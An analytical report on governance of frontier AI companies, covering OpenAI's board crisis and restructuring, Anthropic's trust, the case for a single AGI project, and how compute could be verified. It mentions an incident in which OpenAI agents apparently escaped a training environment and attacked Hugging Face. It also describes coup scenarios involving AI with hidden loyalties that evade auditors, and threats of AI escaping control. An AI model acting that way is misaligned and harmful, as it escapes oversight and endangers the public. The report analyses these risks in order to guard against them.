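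### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They needed nobody else's consent, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no vote and got almost no warning.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

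OpenAI's directors had complete legal control but still lost the dispute over firing Sam Altman. Employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the charity controlling very little. Staff could make the same threat to a future board that wants to hold back a model.

It is less clear that the episode was a conflict between purpose and profit. The directors never publicly described a dispute over safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded in March 2024 that they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Gioino, however, mentions reports that safety was part of the motive. Gioino also notes that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

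Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Altman stayed, while the directors and leading researchers most concerned about safety left. Some who left OpenAI founded competitors, which at least spread scarce expertise among more companies. But two of the best-known founders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, did not put their new companies under the control of a charity or trust.

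### The plan to end the charity's control

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted more money than its capped-profit structure could easily attract. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. In December OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit would own shares and spend its wealth on health care, education and science, but would no longer control the company. The following spring SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a funding round of up to $40 billion and disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

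Former employees and other charities objected. More importantly, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan in court. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, and cited its discussions with the two offices. SoftBank still invested in full, which suggests that ending charitable control mattered less to investors than the original plan implied.

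The charity kept its power because public officials had a legal reason to intervene. Its own directors deserve little credit, because they had supported the plan. An ordinary company could have made the same change without asking the officials.

Investors did get rid of the caps on their returns. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that they had invested $10 billion under a 100-fold cap. The charity's new 26% stake would then be worth more than its old rights only if the company's total payouts stayed below about $1.35 trillion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the charity would collect $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The charity therefore gains from the restructuring if OpenAI does fairly well, but loses if OpenAI earns the sort of profits a monopoly might bring.

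### The Musk verdict

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning the charity's purpose and enriching themselves. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a jury of nine in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. The jurors deliberated for about two hours.

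The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, so the dispute was about when that period began. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and, in his account, removed the limits on profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

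The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late. Jurors also did not decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" for trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

OpenAI won the case, but there was no ruling on whether it had broken its commitments to donors. The verdict shows that even a donor can struggle to enforce a charity's purpose. A donor who sues early may have little evidence that the purpose has changed, but by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue. Enforcement therefore rests mostly on the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the attorneys general.

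### A year under the attorneys general's terms

In June 2026 OpenAI filed to go public, which gave its directors a new reason to worry about what investors would think of non-profit control. The following month it appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the company and the Foundation.

The agreement also required the Foundation to add a director from outside the company's board within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano is a prominent safety researcher and a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, so he was a more independent choice than the agreement required.

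Despite the appointment, the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which a coalition published in October, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent. By its count, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, all except Christiano and Zico Kolter.

The overlap probably matters less for the release of a dangerous model, because the safety committee that Kolter chairs can order a halt itself. But when the Foundation decides who should run the company, or whether to ask for looser terms, the two independent directors could lose every vote nine to two.

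The coalition also objects to directors' personal investments. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The coalition calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A company can properly buy from a supplier its directors partly own if directors with no stake approve the deal, but each director who invests in the supplier leaves fewer who can judge the deal impartially. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the financial regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

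The coalition points out that OpenAI dropped the reference to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams over about two years. It also describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general is investigating. Fried thinks the change to the mission statement matters little, because the agreement still requires the Foundation to attend to safety. The attack is more serious evidence, though it shows a failure of supervision, not necessarily that OpenAI put profit ahead of its purpose. The agreement gave the Foundation power over safety but could not ensure that part-time directors would notice a problem soon enough.

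OpenAI maintains that the Foundation remains in control and that the charity can do more good as the company grows. By December 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This wealth is weak evidence of control, since a charity could give away billions without ever delaying a product. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed several other incidents and asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. It could cite these steps as evidence that it takes the mission seriously.

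### How Anthropic's trust has used its seats

In 2023, Anthropic said its trust would choose a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. *Time* reported in 2024 that the trust would gain the right to choose a majority that November, but the directors it had chosen did not make up a majority until April 2026. That met the four-year deadline, but the majority lasted about a month. It ended when Jay Kreps, the first director the trust had chosen, resigned.

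In October, loops listed the trust's three remaining directors as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official and finance executive; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They have plenty of experience running large organisations, and none comes from AI safety research.

The trustees have also changed often. Of the five who started in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah remains. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but nine months later he was no longer a trustee. The prospectus describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, among other fields, yet the four in office made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a body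 may be able to catch dishonest management, but it is less reassuring if the trustees have to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to sell, because they would depend heavily on what the company's own staff told them.

According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Class A shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. The prospectus also devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including the misuse of AI to build weapons, as Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Shareholders who bought after reading this would find it hard to claim that a costly safety decision surprised them.

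The prospectus is much less definite about the conflict between profit and mission. Anthropic restates the balancing duty of any public benefit corporation and says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts interviewed in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, objected that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its success. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal business.

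The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. One of its four directors needs the approval of a board committee that the founders will probably control, and the trust cannot remove that director without the committee's consent. If the directors side with management, the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority", according to Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley.

Before the flotation, a large enough majority of investors could also end the trust and remove its directors. Fried regards this as the best feature of the design, because trustees who fear dismissal will push the company in their direction but stop before they do serious harm to the business, which makes a crisis like OpenAI's less likely. People who want the trust to protect the public would see the same feature as a flaw, because the trustees would back off when pursuing the mission would hurt the business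 most.

There is no public record of the trust dismissing a director or forcing management to change course. Anthropic did hold back a model because of its hacking abilities, but the people who run the company might have done so without a trust, so the decision doesn't show that the trust works. Fried would want to see the structure work for 10 or 15 years before recommending it to anyone else.

### What scholars of corporate governance conclude

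Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, discussed Anthropic's structure with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), he, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel examined more than 100 sales of American public companies to private equity firms. State laws allowed the directors in all these sales to consider the interests of employees, customers and other groups, as well as shareholders. The directors used their bargaining power to get more money for shareholders, and often for themselves and other executives, but negotiated very little protection for anyone else.

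This finding counts against relying on public benefit corporations alone. Gadinis cites Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as the kind of sale the form is supposed to prevent. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused, but Tallarita's evidence suggests that few would. Listed public benefit corporations such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are also far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and their public purposes are unlikely to require them to give up billions of dollars.

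Unlike the companies in that study, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body outside the shareholders that chooses directors. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that this makes much difference. She compares both companies with Google, an ordinary corporation, and concludes that all three resolve tensions between purpose and profit in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI, since a company that constantly needs new capital has to please those who provide it. The comparison can show that the three companies behave similarly, but not how OpenAI would have behaved if it had been an ordinary corporation from the start. For instance, OpenAI, unlike Google, has had to negotiate with an attorney general over who controls the company.

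Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, worry instead that guardians will use their power and then lose it. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales through its Israeli licensee. In response, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.

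Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after the dispute began, but the directors were probably responsible for only part of that, since the company also warned investors in the same week that rising costs would hurt its profit margins. The licensee ended up with stronger rights than before, which is better evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument. As at OpenAI in 2023, the guardians had formal authority over one decision, but the other side could change the arrangement around them.

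### Companies that foundations own

Fried and Reiter count only three businesses that have given such guardians power over investors. In northern Europe, however, non-profit foundations have controlled large companies through a similar arrangement for more than a century. Denmark has many of these industrial foundations. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk owns about 28% of the shares, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, but has about 77% of the votes. Anyone can buy the listed shares.

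Foundation-owned companies seem to do at least as well as others. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found no sign that foundation ownership made companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange perform worse, as measured by accounting profits, market value and risk-adjusted returns. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies.

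Selection may explain part of the difference in survival. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the comparison leaves out many businesses that would have failed young. Even so, the studies make it hard to argue that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be well run.

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) measures how far 110 Danish industrial foundations stood apart from the management of their companies. Companies performed better when the distance was greater, apparently because the foundation's directors could judge the business as an outside owner would. This is a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to keep the two boards separate. But it suggests that OpenAI's overlapping boards are a weakness even if only financial results matter.

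The Danish evidence only partly applies to AI companies. The Danish foundations usually have a duty to keep a company healthy and spend its dividends on good causes, so they rarely have to choose between the company and their purpose. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, however, might have to stop their companies from selling their best products, and a study of profits and survival cannot show whether they would.

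The other difference is how the companies are funded. Danish foundations keep control partly because their companies pay for growth from their own earnings and borrow little. This makes them less dependent on new investors, who can make their money conditional on a change of control, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024 and 2025. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have raised tens of billions of dollars at a time. The rights of Anthropic's trust don't depend on how many shares it owns, so its votes can't be diluted in the same way, but suppliers and future investors could still ask for new terms.

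Novo Nordisk is one encouraging example. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to an American competitor, its foundation disagreed with the board about how quickly to replace directors. Seven directors, including the chairman, left, and the foundation's chairman took over. The staff did not rebel, and the foundation got its way. But employees and investors also wanted the company to be more competitive, while OpenAI's directors had no such support in 2023.

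### Failure, or concessions under pressure

On one reading of this record, the structures have failed. The only board that openly defied the investors' side lost within a week, and the charity's later directors agreed to give up its control of the company. Investors have removed the profit caps, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trust has never publicly used its power against management.

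On the other reading, the structures changed what investors could get. Outsiders won real concessions from OpenAI, which had to keep a charity in charge, give a safety committee power over releases, and tell directors to ignore shareholders' returns on questions of safety. Nobody could have forced these concessions on OpenAI if it had been an ordinary company. Investors accepted them and still put in money.

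The first reading fits the 2023 crisis, and the second fits the restructuring better. Together they suggest that OpenAI's charitable status has worked mainly by giving public officials legal grounds to intervene, and much less by restraining the company from within. That is a problem for Anthropic's design, which gives an attorney general no comparable part in choosing who controls the company and so depends far more on the trustees being willing to act.

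The best test of non-profit control would be an order to halt a profitable release. Suppose OpenAI's safety committee blocked the release of a finished model that met the company's own thresholds, while competitors were selling something similar. If the order held for several months and the committee's members kept their seats, it would be hard to maintain that investors always prevail. If staff, partners or the other directors forced a reversal within days, the 2025 terms would have proved no stronger than the 2023 board. At Anthropic, the equivalent test would be the trust's directors refusing a release that the founders wanted.

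If the guardians went a long time without halting a product, the reason would be hard to determine, because managers might quietly drop products they expected the guardians to reject. OpenAI and Anthropic could make this record easier to interpret by publishing what their guardians reviewed and what they changed. OpenAI's flotation may test non-profit control sooner. If the company asks for looser terms to get a better price for its shares, the Foundation's directors will have to decide whether to support the request, and the two attorneys general will have to decide whether to grant it.

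## Whether a single project makes abuse of power more or less likely

Merging the leading AI developers would end the race between them but would also put the most capable AI under one management. People who are most worried that a rushed developer will lose control of its AI tend to want fewer projects, while those most worried that someone will use AI to seize power tend to want more.

### Merging the Western companies

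Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if all Western frontier AI development moved into one project, probably close to the US government. It tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it describes the question as very uncertain.

A single project would have less reason to rush because it would have no Western competitor to beat. This benefit may be smaller than it seems, since regulation could slow several companies at once and teams inside a merged project could still compete. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible, and customers may choose the safer product if they can tell which one it is.

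A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen it enough to allow a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China could respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the project. And politicians who had justified the project as the way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

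A merged project would have fewer systems to secure and could get help from government agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start sooner, and its very large staff would give them more people to recruit. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Critics respond that a group of projects is only as secure as its least secure member. Forethought expects that the US government could protect several projects, or force them to protect themselves, but admits that it has no special expertise in security.

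Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Without competitors, the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models cheaply, or at all, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would also grow closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project far more closely than five.

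One remedy is to limit what the project does, for example to training models and testing their safety, while many licensed companies adapt and sell them. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests a similar division of labour. It also warns that a few separate projects could collude, so a world with three of them might still be highly centralised. Forethought worries that a government can reverse such arrangements because they are policies. Companies with competitors, by contrast, have to keep selling good products to survive.

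This judgement depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from loss of control below 10%, and says that many others put it higher. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentration of power in exchange for a slower, better-guarded project.

Some people favour merging AI projects because they expect a single project to emerge anyway and would rather design it early. Forethought doubts that a single project is inevitable. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, two developers can split the market and both make money. Governments could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model.

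### AI workers and the power to refuse

Anyone who seizes a country today needs many people's help, and those people can refuse. In 1973 President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the president. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than the best human experts could remove this check, because leaders could replace the people who might say no. They describe three ways this could happen:

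- An army replaces soldiers with robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. In a crisis, the robots carry out an illegal order.
- A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, until secretly loyal systems control weapons.
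- A few executives or officials keep the best models to themselves, and use them to plan political strategy, design weapons or break into other people's systems.

One of their fictional scenarios combines all three. The director of a centralized US project replaces its researchers with obedient AI, which then builds a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers find nothing, because they have far less expertise in such systems than the project has. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

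The number of projects matters mainly because of the testers' failure. If several developers had similar abilities, they could examine one another's models, and an army could buy from several of them and have the systems monitor each other. With a single project, only its own staff and AI would be able to audit its models, and that AI might share the hidden loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a leading model would still take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. They also cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. This is encouraging if auditors get full access, but the model was much less capable than one that could help run a coup.

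Power could still be abused if there were several projects. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and the same delay could later mean a much larger gap in ability. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI takes over all AI research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as three years at the recent pace. The executives of a company with a four-month lead could then have exclusive access to far stronger AI, even if the company had many competitors.

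The report does not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. It accepts that a merger could reduce other risks, but recommends against merging unless those risks make it necessary.

### A worked comparison

If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, with disastrous results, the probability that all five avoid disaster is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore 22.6%.

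A single project would run the 5% risk of losing control of its AI only once, but somebody might capture the project and use it to seize power. If *c* is the chance of capture when the project keeps control of its AI, the chance of avoiding both outcomes is 0.95 × (1 − *c*). This is higher than 0.95⁵, the chance that five projects would all keep control, only if *c* is below 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%.

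The numbers are invented. The calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad and assumes that nobody could capture any of the five. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster with five projects | A merger is safer if its capture risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Half of each project's 5% comes from a flaw that all five share | 14.4% | 9.9% |
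| All of it comes from a shared flaw | 5.0% | 0% |
| Racing raises the risk at each of the five to 8% | 34.1% | 30.6% |
| The merger makes China speed up, and the hurry raises the single project's own risk to 10% | 22.6% | 14.0% |
| Each of the five also has an independent 2% chance of capture | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| The merger joins only three of the five, and two foreign projects carry on | 22.6% | 9.8% |

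The answer depends heavily on whether projects share flaws. Leading developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so a technique that fails at one company may well fail at all of them, and closing four projects would then remove little risk. The bottom row is closest to the merger that Forethought considers, which would leave out Chinese developers. Joining three American companies would cut the number of projects from five to three, which would justify accepting only about half as much capture risk as a worldwide merger would.

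*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives some formal support to the view that races raise risk. It models companies that choose between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race to AGI even though they expect to be worse off once they reach it. Consolidation helps in some versions of the model. But giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, and a merger that pooled compute would also bring it sooner.

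The dangers are also more connected than the calculation assumes. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems. An attempted coup would therefore give a misaligned AI a chance to take over. If one project is a more tempting target for plotters than any of five, the calculation's 5% for the single project is too low.

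The number of organisations may also be the wrong measure of risk. If each new kind of model carries some chance of disaster, a merged project that builds as many kinds as the five separate projects did would run the same risks. The merger would help only if it led to fewer dangerous experiments or more careful ones.

Making each project safer could reduce risk as much as merging them. If regulation cut the risk at each of the five projects from 5% to 1%, their combined risk would be 4.9%, about the same as for a single project with a 5% risk, without concentrating all the capability in one place. A fivefold cut would be hard for regulators to achieve, but it would also be hard to design a merged project with a low risk of capture.

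On pessimistic estimates, merging projects would still leave the risk far too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, thinks that loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. If each project had a 50% chance of causing disaster, a merger would reduce the overall chance from 97% to 50%. Kokotajlo calls an AI monopoly or oligopoly "terrible" and would slow every developer down instead. Even if governments carried out his group's Plan A, he would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

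### Checks inside a central project

Governments might merge the projects regardless of the arguments against doing so. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make an American government project safer, without taking a position on whether the projects should be merged.

Under this plan, Congress would create a board of civilian experts with the legal power to stop the work. One template is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. At several points, the AI project's engineers would have to show that it was safe to go on: before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. Only a supermajority of the board could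 let them continue.

A separate team would estimate the risk at each point and have no say in what to do about it, so that pressure to continue would not influence the estimate. Any employee could halt a training run immediately but might have to justify the halt within an hour, and the board would decide whether to extend it. The president could also order a halt. Staff whose warnings were ignored could appeal anonymously to a panel outside their chain of command, with a stand-in arguing their case.

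Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit how much AI may speed up the project's research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Without a limit, the board and the staff could keep their formal powers but no longer understand what they were approving.

These measures deal mainly with accidents. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave decisions about its strategic uses to others, so a model that reliably obeyed one person could pass every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside the paper's scope. In case people within the project attempt a coup, the paper suggests preparing for an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but these preparations would be little help if the plotters controlled the army's AI.

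Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards aimed more directly at capture. One team would write the rules for a model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model, so nobody acting alone could insert a hidden loyalty. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights to reveal later tampering. The project would publish its rules, with some military details removed, and the legislature might approve senior appointments. Courts, legislative committees and ideally allied governments would oversee the work.

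Publishing the rules would make it harder for a leader to demand open loyalty from the AI, but outsiders would still need to check that the models followed them. Davidson and colleagues propose giving auditors access to the project's advanced research abilities. This would help auditors keep up with the project, but more people could then misuse or leak those abilities. They also propose that armies develop military AI with systems from several independent projects, which would be impossible in a country that had only one project.

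### Giving other states the power to stop it

A project with several member states could have checks that no single government controls. One proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, would gather most frontier compute in a few closely monitored sites under an international organisation. It builds on the deterrence by sabotage described by Hendrycks and colleagues. The arrangement resembles MAGIC, but member states would keep the means to stop the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off its computers remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could attack the sites, which would be far from cities to limit the harm.

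If six votes were enough to shut down a project in an organisation of twenty states, six members could stop a dangerous project that the other fourteen were protecting, but they could also stop a safe one to win trade concessions. Raising the threshold would make such blackmail harder but would also help a majority collude. Small members, which could not attack a project alone, would depend on the shared power to shut it down.

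Computers are easier to watch and disable if they are at a few remote sites. Spreading the sites across several countries, as Forethought's Intelsat-style plan and Plan A would do in different ways, makes it harder for one host government to seize them all. But a host that copied the weights would need only enough chips to run them, so dispersal works best when no country holds most of the compute.

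The table gives a rough judgement of which checks would help against which danger.

| Check | AI escapes control | The project's leaders seize power | The host government seizes the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert board with supermajority votes | Strong, if it can judge the evidence | Weak, unless it also judges how people use the models | Weak, if the government can replace its members |
| Separate risk monitors | Useful | Weak | Weak |
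| Staff power to halt work | Useful while people still do the work | Useful while people still do the work | Limited |
| Divided duties and outside audits | Useful | Strong, if auditors can keep up | Useful |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Limited | Useful, if outsiders can test the models | Useful, if outsiders can test the models |
| Many companies licensed to sell the models | None | Useful | Useful |
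| Several states able to halt the work | Useful, if they notice in time | Useful, if they notice in time | Strong |
| Computers in several countries | None | Limited | Useful |

The checks are weakest against a hidden loyalty, because other states cannot respond to a plot that nobody has noticed. They may also stop working once the project is powerful enough. An AI that could break into most computer systems might disable the remote switches, and members whose armies depended on the project's models could hardly attack it. Forethought has found no convincing answer to what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks at that point.

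Davidson and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity, so checks that a determined leader could remove might still prevent most attempts. Leaders also have a reason to agree to strong checks early, while none of them knows who will end up in charge.

### What evidence would change the answer

Some of this dispute can be tested. Researchers could use the best available AI to build hidden loyalties into models, then ask auditors with weaker AI to find them. If the auditors usually succeeded, a single project would be much less frightening. If they failed even with full access to the training data and code, the case for keeping several independent developers would be stronger, though each of those developers would also be harder to trust.

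Companies could also compare their failures. If the same faults kept appearing in different companies' models, most of the risk would be shared, and a merger would remove less of it. Simulated attacks could show whether government help can protect two or three companies as well as one. Brundage's plan for a gradual merger could give an early sign of whether China would respond by merging its own developers.

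The chance of capture is much harder to estimate. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but that record comes from a time when a coup needed human soldiers.

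## What inspectors could verify about AI development

Oversight of a joint project and inspection of rival developers both depend on outsiders finding out what developers have done with large numbers of chips. Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to check because they are physical objects that come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Data and algorithms are harder to check because people can copy and hide them.

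### From a rule to a checkable claim

A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague for an inspector to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn such aims into concrete claims. It describes three complementary approaches. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to sites and staff, proof-based verification on evidence that a particular computation took place, and infrastructure-based verification on equipment in the chips or the data centre.

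An article in War on the Rocks gives a demanding example of a rule that inspectors would have to check. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and could carry it out only under monitoring. Suppose they set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a US executive order temporarily required companies to report their models. The operator of a data centre then claims that no undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP took place there last year. To believe this, inspectors need to confirm several smaller claims:

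- The site holds the declared number of chips, of the declared types, and no others.
- Those chips did the jobs that appear in the operator's records.
- The computing time that the records leave unexplained is too short for a forbidden run.
- The site did not share a run with other sites or continue one that began elsewhere.

The agreement also has to define a training run. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stop, and then continue training it with another 9 × 10²⁵. Neither run would break the rule unless the agreement counted their compute together.

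### How long a forbidden run takes

Training compute depends on four quantities, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) combines in a simple formula:

compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of use

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would together do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They would take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to do 10²⁶ FLOP.

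| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of the site's yearly computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 79% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7.9% |
| 1 million | 2.9 days | 0.8% |

The last column shows how thorough inspectors have to be. At the smallest site, they could rule out a forbidden run by explaining only a quarter of the year's computing. With a million chips, they would have to explain more than 99% of it. OpenAI had more than a million chips in total at the end of 2025.

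Inspectors can't assume 40% utilisation either. If the operator somehow got full speed out of all 10,000 chips, the run would take 116 days. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). A similar doubling would cut the 116 days to 58.

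An inspector who relies on this calculation therefore needs to know how many chips ran, their type, the number format they used, how long they ran, and the highest utilisation they could have reached. The inspector also needs to know whether cables connected them to chips elsewhere and whether the job started from an earlier model.

### Chip registers and hidden sites

A chip register like the one Belfield proposes is practical because few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, that three firms produce the fast memory AI chips need, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at these plants could compare the number of chips produced with the number that reached registered data centres.

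The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps similar accounts, for which nuclear facilities must give it an itemised list of the material they hold. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. A data centre's list would cover its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment, and the inspectors would keep it confidential. Krawec rates the feasibility of such a list as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

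Krawec is more hopeful about tools that need less authority. Krawec gives a medium rating to companies voluntarily reporting more about their computing and outside audits. A public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without permission. The database would miss whatever companies and governments kept secret. The nuclear agency deals with this problem by comparing public information with states' declarations and its own measurements, and an AI inspectorate could do the same.

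Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies, which the chip would sign with a secret key. A chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But somebody who extracted the key could install it in another device near the server and move the real chip anywhere.

A register of new chips would not reveal where existing ones are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could match only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting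 their cooling equipment. Below that size, data centres look more and more like ordinary buildings.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would both track chips and look for secret data centres, but they think tracking chips is more reliable because a hidden site of just under 10 megawatts could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days. Ten hidden sites with 5,000 chips each would need about 58 days if they could train together without losing speed.

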